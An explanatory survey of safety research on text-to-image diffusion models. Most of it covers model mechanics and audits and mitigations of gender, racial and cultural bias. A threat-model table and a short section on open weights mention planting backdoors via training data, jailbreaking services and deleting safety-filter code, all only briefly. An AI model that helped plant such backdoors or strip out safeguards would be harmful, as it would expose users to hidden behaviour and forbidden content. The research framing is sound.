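# Safety research on diffusion image models: bias, concept erasure, poisoning and jailbreaks

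## How text-to-image diffusion models work and where they can fail

A text-to-image diffusion model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Examples include Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

Safety research on these models follows four lines, each concerned with a different stage between the training data and the finished picture. Some researchers measure social bias, such as how often a model draws a nurse as a woman. Others try to erase a concept from a trained model, where a concept is anything a prompt can name and a model can draw, such as an object, a person, an artist's style or nudity. Poisoning research studies how people can add or alter training pictures to make a model trained on them misbehave. Jailbreak research studies inputs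 that get a forbidden picture out of a system with safeguards.

### One prompt, step by step

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and an autoencoder that converts pictures to and from a compressed form. When a user types "a nurse in the style of Van Gogh" into Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early version of the model, the text encoder runs first. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns them into a list of vectors, written c. Stable Diffusion typically takes this encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

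Latent diffusion models remove noise from a compressed form of the picture rather than from its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this change to save computation. The strongest pixel-based models of the time often took hundreds of GPU days to train, and much of that computation went into detail that people can barely perceive. Their encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, the latent z, and their decoder turns a latent back into a picture in a single pass. In Stable Diffusion 3, a later version, a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels with three colour values each becomes a grid of 128 × 128 cells with sixteen values each, a twelfth as many numbers.

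To train the noise-removing network, developers take the latent z₀ of a training picture and mix it with noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here ε is a grid of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the same size as z₀, and t is the noise level, from 1 to a last step T. The number ᾱ_t, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the picture survives. Each step s adds a little noise with variance β_s, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β_s) up to step t, so it shrinks as t grows. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which showed that diffusion models could produce high-quality images, used 1,000 steps and increased β evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the picture has a weight of about 0.28 at the halfway point and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At the last step, the picture's weight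 is below 0.01.

The network receives z_t, the step t and the prompt vectors c, and predicts the noise. Its training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The symbol ε_θ stands for the network with its weights θ (the numbers that training adjusts), and the double bars denote the distance between true and predicted noise. 𝔼 is an average over training pictures with their captions, noise samples and steps. The loss cannot fall to zero, because many different pictures could have produced the same noisy grid. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the ideal prediction is the average noise given the noisy image. That average reflects the proportions of different pictures in the training data. If most pictures with the caption "nurse" show women,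 the prediction that minimises the loss leans towards a woman, even if no one intends it.

Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts with a latent of pure noise. At each step, it uses the network to predict the noise in the latent, subtracts part of that prediction, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise, repeating until it reaches step zero.

At each step Stable Diffusion also strengthens the influence of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, a rule that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the caption at random with some fixed probability, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. The sampler then combines the two predictions:

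$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here ∅ is the empty prompt, s is the guidance scale, and ε̃ is the prediction that the sampler uses. The formula omits the step t for brevity. The difference in brackets is how the prompt changes the prediction. With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, with s = 1 the sampler uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and a larger s moves the prediction further in the same direction. Ho and Salimans write the rule with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.

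Stronger guidance makes individual images look better but makes the set of images less diverse. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three overlapping clusters of points. Strong guidance pushes each cluster away from its neighbours and concentrates most of its points in a smaller region. In pictures of people, the same effect could favour those who are typical of the training data, although a toy example with three clusters is weak evidence for that.

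After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. Some systems add safety filters around this process. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats and countermeasures, describes two common ones, a prompt filter and a safety checker, and notes that neither requires changing the model's weights. The model can therefore still generate everything it could before the filters were added.

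### How words reach parts of the image

Inside the network, the prompt acts on the image through cross-attention layers. Each one computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each position in the latent grid supplies a query vector (a row of Q), and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). During training, the network learns the matrices that produce these vectors. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax function converts them into weights that sum to one for each position. Each position then receives a weighted average of the tokens' values, so a position that gives most of its weight to "nurse" takes most of its information from that word.

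Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, examined these weights in Imagen. Positions that became part of a bear gave high weight to the word "bear", and the layout of the picture was already fixed in the early steps. When they changed the kind of cake in the prompt "lemon cake" but kept the same starting noise, the new picture had a completely different structure. When they also copied the attention weights from the first run, the composition stayed and only the cake changed. Copying the weights at every step could preserve too much of the original picture. In one example, a prompt for a car produced a bicycle because the original picture had contained one. The evidence consists of example pictures, with no success rates. But because the researchers changed the weights directly, it supports the claim that the weights affect the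 composition, which a map of the weights alone could not.

The key and value matrices are an obvious target for anyone who wants to change how a word affects the image. Kim and Qi list many erasure methods that edit them.

### From U-Nets to flow-matching transformers

Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks its grid in stages and then enlarges it. This U-Net has cross-attention layers at several of those stages. Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models use a different network and predict a different quantity.

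Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, mix picture and noise along a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network learns the velocity v = ε − z₀, the direction from picture to noise, and the sampler follows it in reverse from t = 1 to t = 0. This is called flow matching, and the straight-line version is called rectified flow. Curved paths need many small steps, while a perfectly straight path would need only one.

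Esser and colleagues trained 61 variants on two datasets and ranked them under 24 combinations of dataset and sampling settings. With the straight line alone, rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67 (lower is better), behind the noise-prediction recipe of earlier latent diffusion models at 2.88. Rectified flow had the best average rank, 1.54, once they trained more often on intermediate noise levels, where the prediction is hardest.

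Velocity and noise predictions can be computed from each other, because their definitions imply that ε = z_t + (1 − t)v. *ConceptAttention* (2025), a study of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, therefore refers to both as diffusion models for convenience. Guidance also works with v in place of ε.

The change of network matters more for safety methods. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. It cuts the latent into patches of 2 × 2 cells and joins them with the text tokens in one sequence. Text and image keep separate weights, but attention runs over the whole sequence. The text vectors therefore change as the image takes shape, whereas in the U-Net they stay fixed. Esser and colleagues found that this design clearly outperformed a transformer with ordinary cross-attention when they compared the two on 12 million captioned pictures. An erasure method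 written for a U-Net's cross-attention layers has to be redesigned for Stable Diffusion 3, which has no identical layers to edit.

By 2026, research papers treat these transformers as the current design. *DiTailed* (2026) credits large rectified-flow models with setting new benchmarks for visual quality, and *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards large flow-matching transformers. Some image generators use autoregression instead of diffusion, producing a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. Companies that sell image generation only as a service often don't publish their designs, so papers are a better guide to downloadable models than to commercial ones.

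Safety experiments often use older models. In *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tabulated which models earlier studies had tested. Every fairness study in their table used Stable Diffusion, and most used nothing else. Much of the literature tests version 1.4. Tae and colleagues still used it in September 2026, alongside FLUX.1-dev, and observed that existing erasure methods mainly target U-Nets of the Stable Diffusion type. Researchers have to test whether results from version 1.4 also hold for flow-matching transformers.

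### Training pictures from the open web

The network needs a great many pairs of pictures and captions to learn from. The best-known public collection, LAION-5B, contains 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text (*LAION-5B*, 2022). *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION-5B was built. Its makers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the addresses of pictures and the alt text that page authors had written for them. They discarded small or broken files, used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text, and dropped about 90% of the pairs as poor matches. They also added automatic labels for adult content, watermarks and toxic material.

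The dataset is too large for anyone to look at every pair. It contained an estimated 700 million duplicates and links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The discovery of that material led the organisation behind LAION to release a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. Because of how the data is collected, anyone who puts a picture with alt text on a public page may be contributing to a training set, including an illustrator with a portfolio site who never agreed to it and someone who posts pictures in the hope of corrupting a model.

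Developers filter the data further before training. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues removed images that detectors flagged as sexually explicit, images that scored low for aesthetics, and near-duplicates, which a model might otherwise reproduce. They also had a vision-language model write new captions for half of the data, because web captions tend to name the main subject and leave out background and composition. With the new captions, the overall score on a benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts rose from 43% to 50%. Each of these choices affects which words the model associates with which pictures, and so what it draws by default.

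### Open weights and the attacker's access

Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev have open weights, so anyone can download the trained network and run it outside the publisher's control. The safety filter is separate code, and users can delete the line that calls it. They can also train the model further on any pictures they choose, including pictures of a concept the publisher had removed. This takes modest equipment. Tae and colleagues used a single data-centre GPU for all their retraining and testing on both models.

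Openness also helps researchers, who can inspect or edit a network only if they have its weights. Most of what the field has learned about erasure and cross-attention comes from models that anyone can download.

Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access an attacker can have to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, architecture and code. With grey-box access, the attacker can extract the intermediate output of each denoising step but has no access to the weights. With black-box access, the attacker receives only the finished images. Wei and colleagues call the black-box setting the most realistic, which is true for commercial services, but white-box access is normal for models with open weights.

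### Where the four problems arise

Bias and poisoning enter through the training data. Erasure usually changes the weights of the trained model. Jailbreaks come last, when a user tries to get past the safeguards of the deployed service. This division is approximate. The text encoder may bring in associations from its own training data, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates) can arrive in a model that a developer downloads from a third party, and some erasure methods adjust the sampling instead of the weights.

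A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The table gives the usual ones.

| Case | Goal | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | None, since there is no attacker | None needed | Ordinary prompts |
| An artist poisons their own pictures | Keep models from learning the work without consent | Often only a public model, as a stand-in for the unknown one | The artist's own images, before a scraper collects them |
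| An attacker plants a backdoor | Hidden behaviour that a trigger activates | Anything from the caption format to the full training recipe | Part of the training data, or a model that others will download |
| Someone restores an erased concept | Make the model draw the concept again | The concept's name, often the original model too | The weights, or prompts alone |
| A user jailbreaks a service | Obtain a forbidden picture | What the service returns and refuses | Prompts, sometimes input images |

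Bias fits the scheme badly because the harm comes from ordinary use, so researchers cannot measure it by counting successful attacks. They have to generate many images and compare the mix of people in them with a reference mix, and the choice of reference is open to dispute.

Artists who poison their own images use a technique that resembles an attack, but they are defending their work against developers who train on it without asking. A tool that removes poisoned images from a training set may protect users from a backdoor and also take away the artists' defence.

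## Measuring social bias in generated images

An audit of social bias begins with a prompt, such as "a photo of a nurse", that leaves out the attribute under study. Researchers generate many images from the prompt and label the apparent gender, skin tone or culture of the people in them. They then compare the share of each group with a reference distribution, the mix of groups chosen as the standard. Choices at each step affect the result and sometimes reverse it.

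In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) grouped 36 papers by the kinds of bias they studied: gender, skin tone and geo-cultural. Some gender studies examined whom a model draws when the prompt says only "a person", and which occupations, traits and interests it associates with men or women. Others examined stereotypical objects such as ties and handbags, image quality, who is shown in the powerful role, and sexual content. Skin-tone studies covered occupations, traits and the people a model draws by default. Geo-cultural studies examined which cultures a model treats as normal and which it draws as stereotypes.

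Of the 36 papers, 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those studied occupations. Only six looked at geo-cultural bias, and only six considered more than two genders. Occupations are convenient to study because governments publish figures on who works in them, which researchers can compare with the images.

### Prompts and sample sizes

Measured bias can depend on how a prompt is worded, so testing only one wording can mislead. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, but "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), an audit of six open-weight models, reports that the word "corporate" shifted the images towards men and "beautiful" shifted them towards women. The effect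 was strong in FLUX.1-dev and two Stable Diffusion models but very weak in Qwen-Image.

The number of images matters too. If a model draws a man with probability p, the 95% margin of error for n images is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At p = 0.5 that is 10 percentage points for 100 images and 22 points for 20 images.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) measured how much the share of men in generated images varied with the wording of the prompt, using five wordings with 20 images each for every occupation and model. The average standard deviation was 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and they concluded that newer models depend more on phrasing. But much of each figure may be noise. With 20 images per wording, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly balanced occupation, and almost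 none for one where nearly every image shows a man. This could also explain part of their finding that phrasing matters more for traditionally female occupations, where the shares were closer to half.

Audits usually keep the sampling settings fixed. Gupta and Brown used a guidance scale of 7.5 throughout. They acknowledged that many users change it or list things the model should avoid, and that these users may get a different mix of people. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studies how sampling settings change the gender of the lawyers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates.

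### Labelling people who do not exist

Some researchers ask people to label the gender or ethnicity of the people in generated images, but more often they use a classifier or a model that answers questions about pictures. All three methods share a problem that is central to *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), which is that a generated person has no gender or ethnicity. Unlike someone in a real photograph, a generated person can't say how they identify, so the label only describes how a viewer, or a classifier trained on viewers' judgements, interprets hair, clothes and skin.

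A classifier with two gender labels also has to label every figure a man or a woman, so it cannot detect how often a model draws someone who looks non-binary or how often the picture is ambiguous. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP as their classifier and kept only images for which its confidence was at least 90%. This removes doubtful labels but also excludes androgynous figures from the count. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder, so the generator and the classifier may share associations that such an audit would miss.

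Race is harder to label than gender, even in photographs. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled people in a web dataset of 400 million captioned pictures, an earlier and smaller relative of LAION-5B. To check their classifier, they had two people label 648 images. The two annotators' agreement on race or ethnicity had a Cohen's kappa of 0.654 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement between people and the classifier was almost the same, at 0.638. Annotators often disagreed over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. On gender, the classifier and the annotators never confused men with women, although the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

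Some audits measure skin tone instead by matching a face to a scale of shades. This is closer to a physical measurement, but lighting changes the result, and skin tone is a poor substitute for ethnicity.

Luccioni and colleagues compared images by cluster instead of labelling them individually. To form the clusters, they generated 2,040 pictures from 68 prompts that varied by gender and ethnicity, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work". They used BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to turn each picture into a vector, and grouped the vectors into 24 clusters. They then assigned each picture of an occupation to a cluster. The largest cluster, formed mainly from prompts for White men and prompts that left gender unspecified, received 40.1% of the occupation images. Clusters can reveal gaps that separate counts of gender and ethnicity miss. For example, a model could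 draw many women and many Black people but hardly any Black women. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) examines race and gender together for the same reason, across five open and closed systems.

The clusters depend on what the generators draw when prompted for a "Black woman", which may itself be a stereotype, and on BLIP, which has its own biases.

### Choosing a reference distribution

Suppose that 100 images of one occupation show 90 men and 10 women. (The numbers are invented.) A common way to compare two distributions p and q is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

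$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

The distance for the same set of images depends on the reference used. Against parity, with half men and half women, it is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.40. Against a workforce that is 60% male, it is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30. If the workforce were 95% male, the distance would be 0.05, and the model would be drawing slightly too many women.

Parity is the natural standard if a neutral prompt should not favour either group. Comparing the images with workforce data tests whether they match the present labour market, which makes existing inequality the target. Comparing them with the training data tests whether the model has changed the proportions it learned from.

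Gupta and Brown's results show how much this choice matters. They generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion and compared them with parity and with US workforce figures. SDXL in the table is the 2023 version of the model.

| Model | Images labelled as men | Average distance from parity (points) | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce (points) |
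|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is clearly the best of the four models when measured against workforce figures, but no better than version 1.5 when measured against parity. The two measures can disagree because drawing more women in jobs that women mostly do can bring a model closer to the workforce figures while taking it further from parity.

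To compare images with workforce figures, researchers must also match a word in a prompt to an official category. Gupta and Brown used 46% as the share of women among cleaners, a weighted average of janitors (29%) and maids and housekeepers (89%). Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners in their images. The shortfall is 9 to 21 points if "cleaner" means a janitor and 69 to 81 points if it means a housekeeper. "Scientist" is similarly ambiguous because the official category combines physics, where about 20% are women, with psychology, where about 75% are.

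For some prompts, matching official statistics is a doubtful goal. Wan and colleagues cite a finding that over 80% of the people Stable Diffusion drew as "inmates" had dark skin, while people of colour make up less than half of US prisoners. The model exaggerated the real proportion, but one that matched it exactly would not necessarily be fair, since the prison population reflects how police and courts treat people.

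### The first audits

In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) tested diffusion models and older generators that produce an image piece by piece. They used neutral occupation prompts and had software and human annotators label gender and skin tone in the images. They concluded that the models learn specific gender and skin tone biases from web pictures and their captions. Stable Diffusion favoured particular genders and skin tones more strongly than minDALL-E, one of the older generators.

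In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues extended the measurement of bias from counting people in each group to examining the content of stereotypes. According to Wan and colleagues, Bianchi's team found that Stable Diffusion drew "attractive" people as white and "poor" people as people of colour. The team also compared the share of non-white people in the images with real-world statistics and reported that stereotypes persisted when the prompt asked for the opposite.

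*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with the first version of Stable Diffusion. It used prompts about people, occupations, traits and everyday situations, and measured bias by gender, race, age and geography. Most audits since then have been narrower.

Luccioni and colleagues produced the most detailed comparison with the labour market. They took 146 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and generated images of each with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. They ranked the occupations by the share of their workers who are women and divided the list into fifths. The table gives the share of images that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

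| Occupations, from fewest to most women | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matched the workforce's share of women in the most male and most female occupations but generated too few women in the occupations between them, so an audit restricted to nurses and engineers would have missed its largest errors. DALL-E 2 generated few women except in the most female occupations. Its images also barely reflected racial differences between occupations. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, 22.1% of the workforce is Black, but only 4.5% of DALL-E 2's images fell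 into clusters associated with "Black", compared with about 16% for each of the two Stable Diffusion versions.

DALL-E 2 was available only as a service, and OpenAI had announced in July 2022 that it had added a technique to make the model's images of people more diverse. Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether the service altered their prompts, or even whether they were using the same model from day to day. Their results therefore describe the service rather than the network alone.

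They also tested eleven popular models that other developers had built from Stable Diffusion. These differed noticeably in how often they drew women and Black people. Further training on a smaller set of pictures can evidently change these rates, so an audit of a base model is a poor guide to bias in models built from it.

### Audits of newer models

Gupta and Brown found no steady improvement between generations. The share of men rose with SDXL and then fell with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Much of the fall came from a few occupations. Between 76% and 83% of the teachers generated by the three earlier models were men, compared with 45% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Among pilots, the share of men rose from 80–88% to 98%. The share of people the classifier labelled as white rose slightly, from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

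Other audits of the same models disagree with these numbers. *Beyond the Prompt* reports that all six models it tested, including SDXL, drew nurses only as women, whereas Gupta and Brown classified 40% of SDXL's nurses as men. Different wordings may explain part of that gap. Image size may also contribute, since Gupta and Brown generated images of 512 × 512 pixels, while Stability AI designed SDXL for 1024 × 1024. DeepFace, the classifier they used, may also have mistaken women for men, as its developers trained it mainly on photographs of real people. Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could explain an overall share of 76.4% men, but the nurse results make such an error more plausible, at least in some occupations. In their manual check, a single reviewer agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 images.

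Earlier results for cleaners conflict as well. Luccioni and colleagues found that the share of captions mentioning women was 20 percentage points higher than women's share of the workforce in that occupation, averaged over the three systems they tested. Gupta and Brown found far too few women in generated images of cleaners.

*BiasIG* (2026) benchmarked eight models and found that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but did much worse on racial diversity. SDXL was among the fairly balanced models, although it generated the highest share of men of the four models that Gupta and Brown tested. The models also followed stereotypes in pictures of several people together, which an audit of single portraits cannot detect. Together, these studies support the broad claim that current models still stereotype occupations, but they do not support a precise ranking of models because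 their prompts, settings and classifiers differ too much.

Bias still differs substantially between models. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qwen-Image and SDXL drew men in most hospital roles, HiDream-I1-dev gave mixed results, and FLUX.1-dev drew women in most roles. All six models tested drew surgeons mainly as men. A newer model can therefore have a different, or even opposite, bias from its predecessor.

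There is less evidence on commercial systems. Gupta and Brown generated 100 images with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 20 for each of five occupations. Men made up 80% of the programmers, compared with 97–100% in the open models. All of the construction workers were men. They chose these occupations because the open models had stereotyped them most, so the comparison favours GPT-image-1.

Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, built a website where users rated bias in images from five models, including the commercial systems DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1. Established bias metrics agreed only partly with those ratings. A metric that compares shares of men and women may miss things that users notice, such as how a person is dressed or posed.

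The largest survey of models, *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 on pictures of objects rather than people. It generated three images of each of 100 random objects and measured which unrequested objects appeared and how often the requested one was missing, so a tree behind an apple counts as bias. The survey found that general-purpose models had become less biased over time and that models adapted to particular art styles were more biased. Because of how it measured bias, this trend is not evidence that gender or racial bias has declined.

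### Do models exaggerate the bias in their data?

Some researchers say that a model amplifies bias when its images are more skewed than the real world. Others compare the images with the training data, which is the only way to tell whether the model itself adds anything. Seshadri and colleagues made the second comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation they took G, the percentage of women in the generated images, and T, the percentage of women in training images whose captions mention the occupation. They defined amplification as

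$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

In their example, 25% of the training images of engineers show women, but only 10% of the generated ones do, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. Version 1.4 appeared to amplify bias by an average of 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts. They left out occupations where the training and generated images leaned in opposite directions.

They then noticed that people write captions differently from prompts, in that captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics had a caption that gave the person's gender, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic" gives no gender, so it resembles captions that mostly accompany pictures of men. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images.

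A word can also have a different meaning in the training captions than in the generated images. In the captions, "president" often meant the head of a company or a sports organisation, while Stable Diffusion usually drew a head of state.

Seshadri and colleagues corrected for these differences. Removing captions that mention gender reduced average amplification from 12.57 to 8.66 points. Selecting the 500 captions for each occupation whose wording was closest to the prompt reduced it to 6.76 when done alone, and combining the two corrections reduced it to 4.35. When they used the original training captions as prompts, amplification was only 0.68 points. Many of those captions state the gender, which makes it easy for the generated images to match the training data, but even for captions that do not, amplification was 2.05 points.

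This is strong evidence that most of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike texts. After both corrections, a small amount remained, and it was statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts. Classifier-free guidance and the text encoder, whose training data OpenAI has not published, could both contribute to it, but Seshadri and colleagues did not separate their effects.

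The correction also matters less to users than to researchers, because users write short prompts without gender words. When they ask for an engineer, they get a woman 10% of the time, although women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images. A developer who balances a dataset's images without looking at the captions may therefore change less than expected.

Girrbach and colleagues studied the link between data and model on a larger scale. They detected and labelled nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, of whom about 42% were men and 35% women, with the rest mixed or unclear. For thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often pictures with that word in the caption showed women. They then generated about 100 images per word with each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion and fitted a straight line relating the share of women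 in these images to the share in the dataset. The line explained 63–64% of the variation between words.

That figure shows that the data predict which words a model will associate with women. It does not measure amplification, because a model that doubled every imbalance in its data would also produce points on a straight line, only a steeper one. The two Stable Diffusion versions had also trained on parts of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M was an approximation of their training data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not white.

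Developers can also change the proportions before training begins. According to Luccioni and colleagues, OpenAI found that its filter for explicit images had increased bias in DALL-E 2, and had to correct for it.

### Cultural and geographic bias

When a prompt such as "a house" or "a wedding" doesn't specify a culture, image models default to one, just as they default to a gender for a nurse. Wan and colleagues report that models tend to draw people and objects from over-represented places such as the United States, and that they associate some regions with harmful stereotypes, such as Africa with poverty.

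The audit procedure is harder to apply here because a classifier with a few fixed labels cannot determine whether a street looks right for Lagos, so researchers rely more on human judgement. Abhipsa Basu and colleagues asked people to rate how realistic the generated images were for different countries. Akshita Jha and colleagues had annotators look for visual stereotypes of 135 identity groups. The results depend on who does the rating, because someone who has never lived in a country may recognise a stereotype of it more readily than an accurate image.

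The choice of reference is also less clear than for occupations. A researcher could compare pictures of "a house" with the distribution of the world's population, with where the model's users live, or with equal shares for every country. No official statistic settles which of these a neutral prompt should produce. Even for occupations, Luccioni and colleagues, like Gupta and Brown, used US workforce data to audit models that people use worldwide.

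The language of a prompt can also affect bias. Lukas Struppek and colleagues measured how characters from particular scripts change the culture or skin tone shown in the generated images. Felix Friedrich and colleagues built a set of prompts in ten languages to test for gender bias that an English-only audit cannot detect.

Some cultural stereotypes in generated images may come from the training data. Girrbach and colleagues found that people who appeared Middle Eastern were about three times as common in LAION-400M images with crime-related captions as in the dataset overall, and people who appeared Black were about one and a half times as common. Firearms and the military were among the topics most strongly associated with men who appeared Middle Eastern, while general subjects such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers were associated with people who appeared White.

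## Reducing social bias

Rebalancing the training data would be the most direct way to reduce these biases, but also the hardest. A developer would have to balance the dataset for every attribute at once and then retrain the model. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GLIDE, an early OpenAI model that remained biased and became worse at generalising after its developers filtered its training images. Most researchers therefore change the prompt, the sampling or the weights of a trained model instead.

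### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest method adds words to the prompt before the text encoder runs. It needs no training and leaves the image model unchanged. In one version, software changes "a photo of a lawyer" to "a photo of a female lawyer" half the time and "a photo of a male lawyer" the other half. Hritik Bansal and colleagues proposed a less direct version called ethical intervention, which appends a reminder such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" and leaves the proportion of men and women to the model.

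Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ITI-GEN*, tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alongside their own method, ITI-GEN, which learns new tokens instead of adding words. For each attribute they generated 200 images from each of five prompts, such as "a headshot of a doctor". They measured how far the images were from an equal split with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1/K}$$

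Here K is the number of groups and p_i is the share of images in group i. D is 0 if the images are split equally among the groups. If every image falls into one group, D is ln K, which is 0.693 for two groups, 1.386 for four and 2.773 for sixteen.

| Attribute | Unchanged model | Reminder added | Group named | ITI-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.343 | 0.143 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| Young or not | 0.578 | 0.423 | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
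| Pale skin or not | 0.308 | 0.644 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 0.375 | 0.531 | 0.371 | 0.0002 |
| Moustache or not | 0.111 | 0.693 | 0.241 | 0.0005 |
| Gender and age | 0.882 | 0.361 | 0.0035 | 0.0001 |
| Gender, age, eyeglasses and smile | 1.406 | 1.311 | 0.476 | 0.094 |

The reminder helped with gender and age but made the balance worse for skin, eyeglasses and moustaches. With the reminder about moustaches, every image fell into the same category. Naming the group worked almost perfectly for gender, where ITI-GEN did better by at most a few images in a thousand. Naming the group barely helped with eyeglasses, possibly because half the prompts have to rule eyeglasses out and mentioning them may make the model draw them.

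A commercial service can have a language model rewrite users' prompts to reduce bias. Because a language model processes the whole sentence, it could add a gender to "a lawyer" but leave "my grandmother, a lawyer" unchanged. However, outsiders may never see the rewritten prompt, a problem Luccioni and colleagues already faced with DALL-E 2. Researchers usually test debiasing on open models without a rewriter, so their results are weak evidence of how well it works in a service that uses one.

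### Learning new prompt tokens

Some categories, such as the fourth of six skin shades, are hard to describe in a prompt, so ITI-GEN learns them from pictures. It takes a prompt, such as "a headshot of a person", and about 25 reference images per category. For each category, it learns three extra tokens, which follow the prompt and correspond to no real word. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers, so an attribute with two categories requires only 4,608 numbers.

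The method uses CLIP to compare pictures with prompts. Let Δ_I be the average CLIP vector of the reference images in one category minus the average for another, and let Δ_P be the same difference for the prompts with their new tokens. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{dir}} = 1-\cos(\Delta_I,\Delta_P)$$

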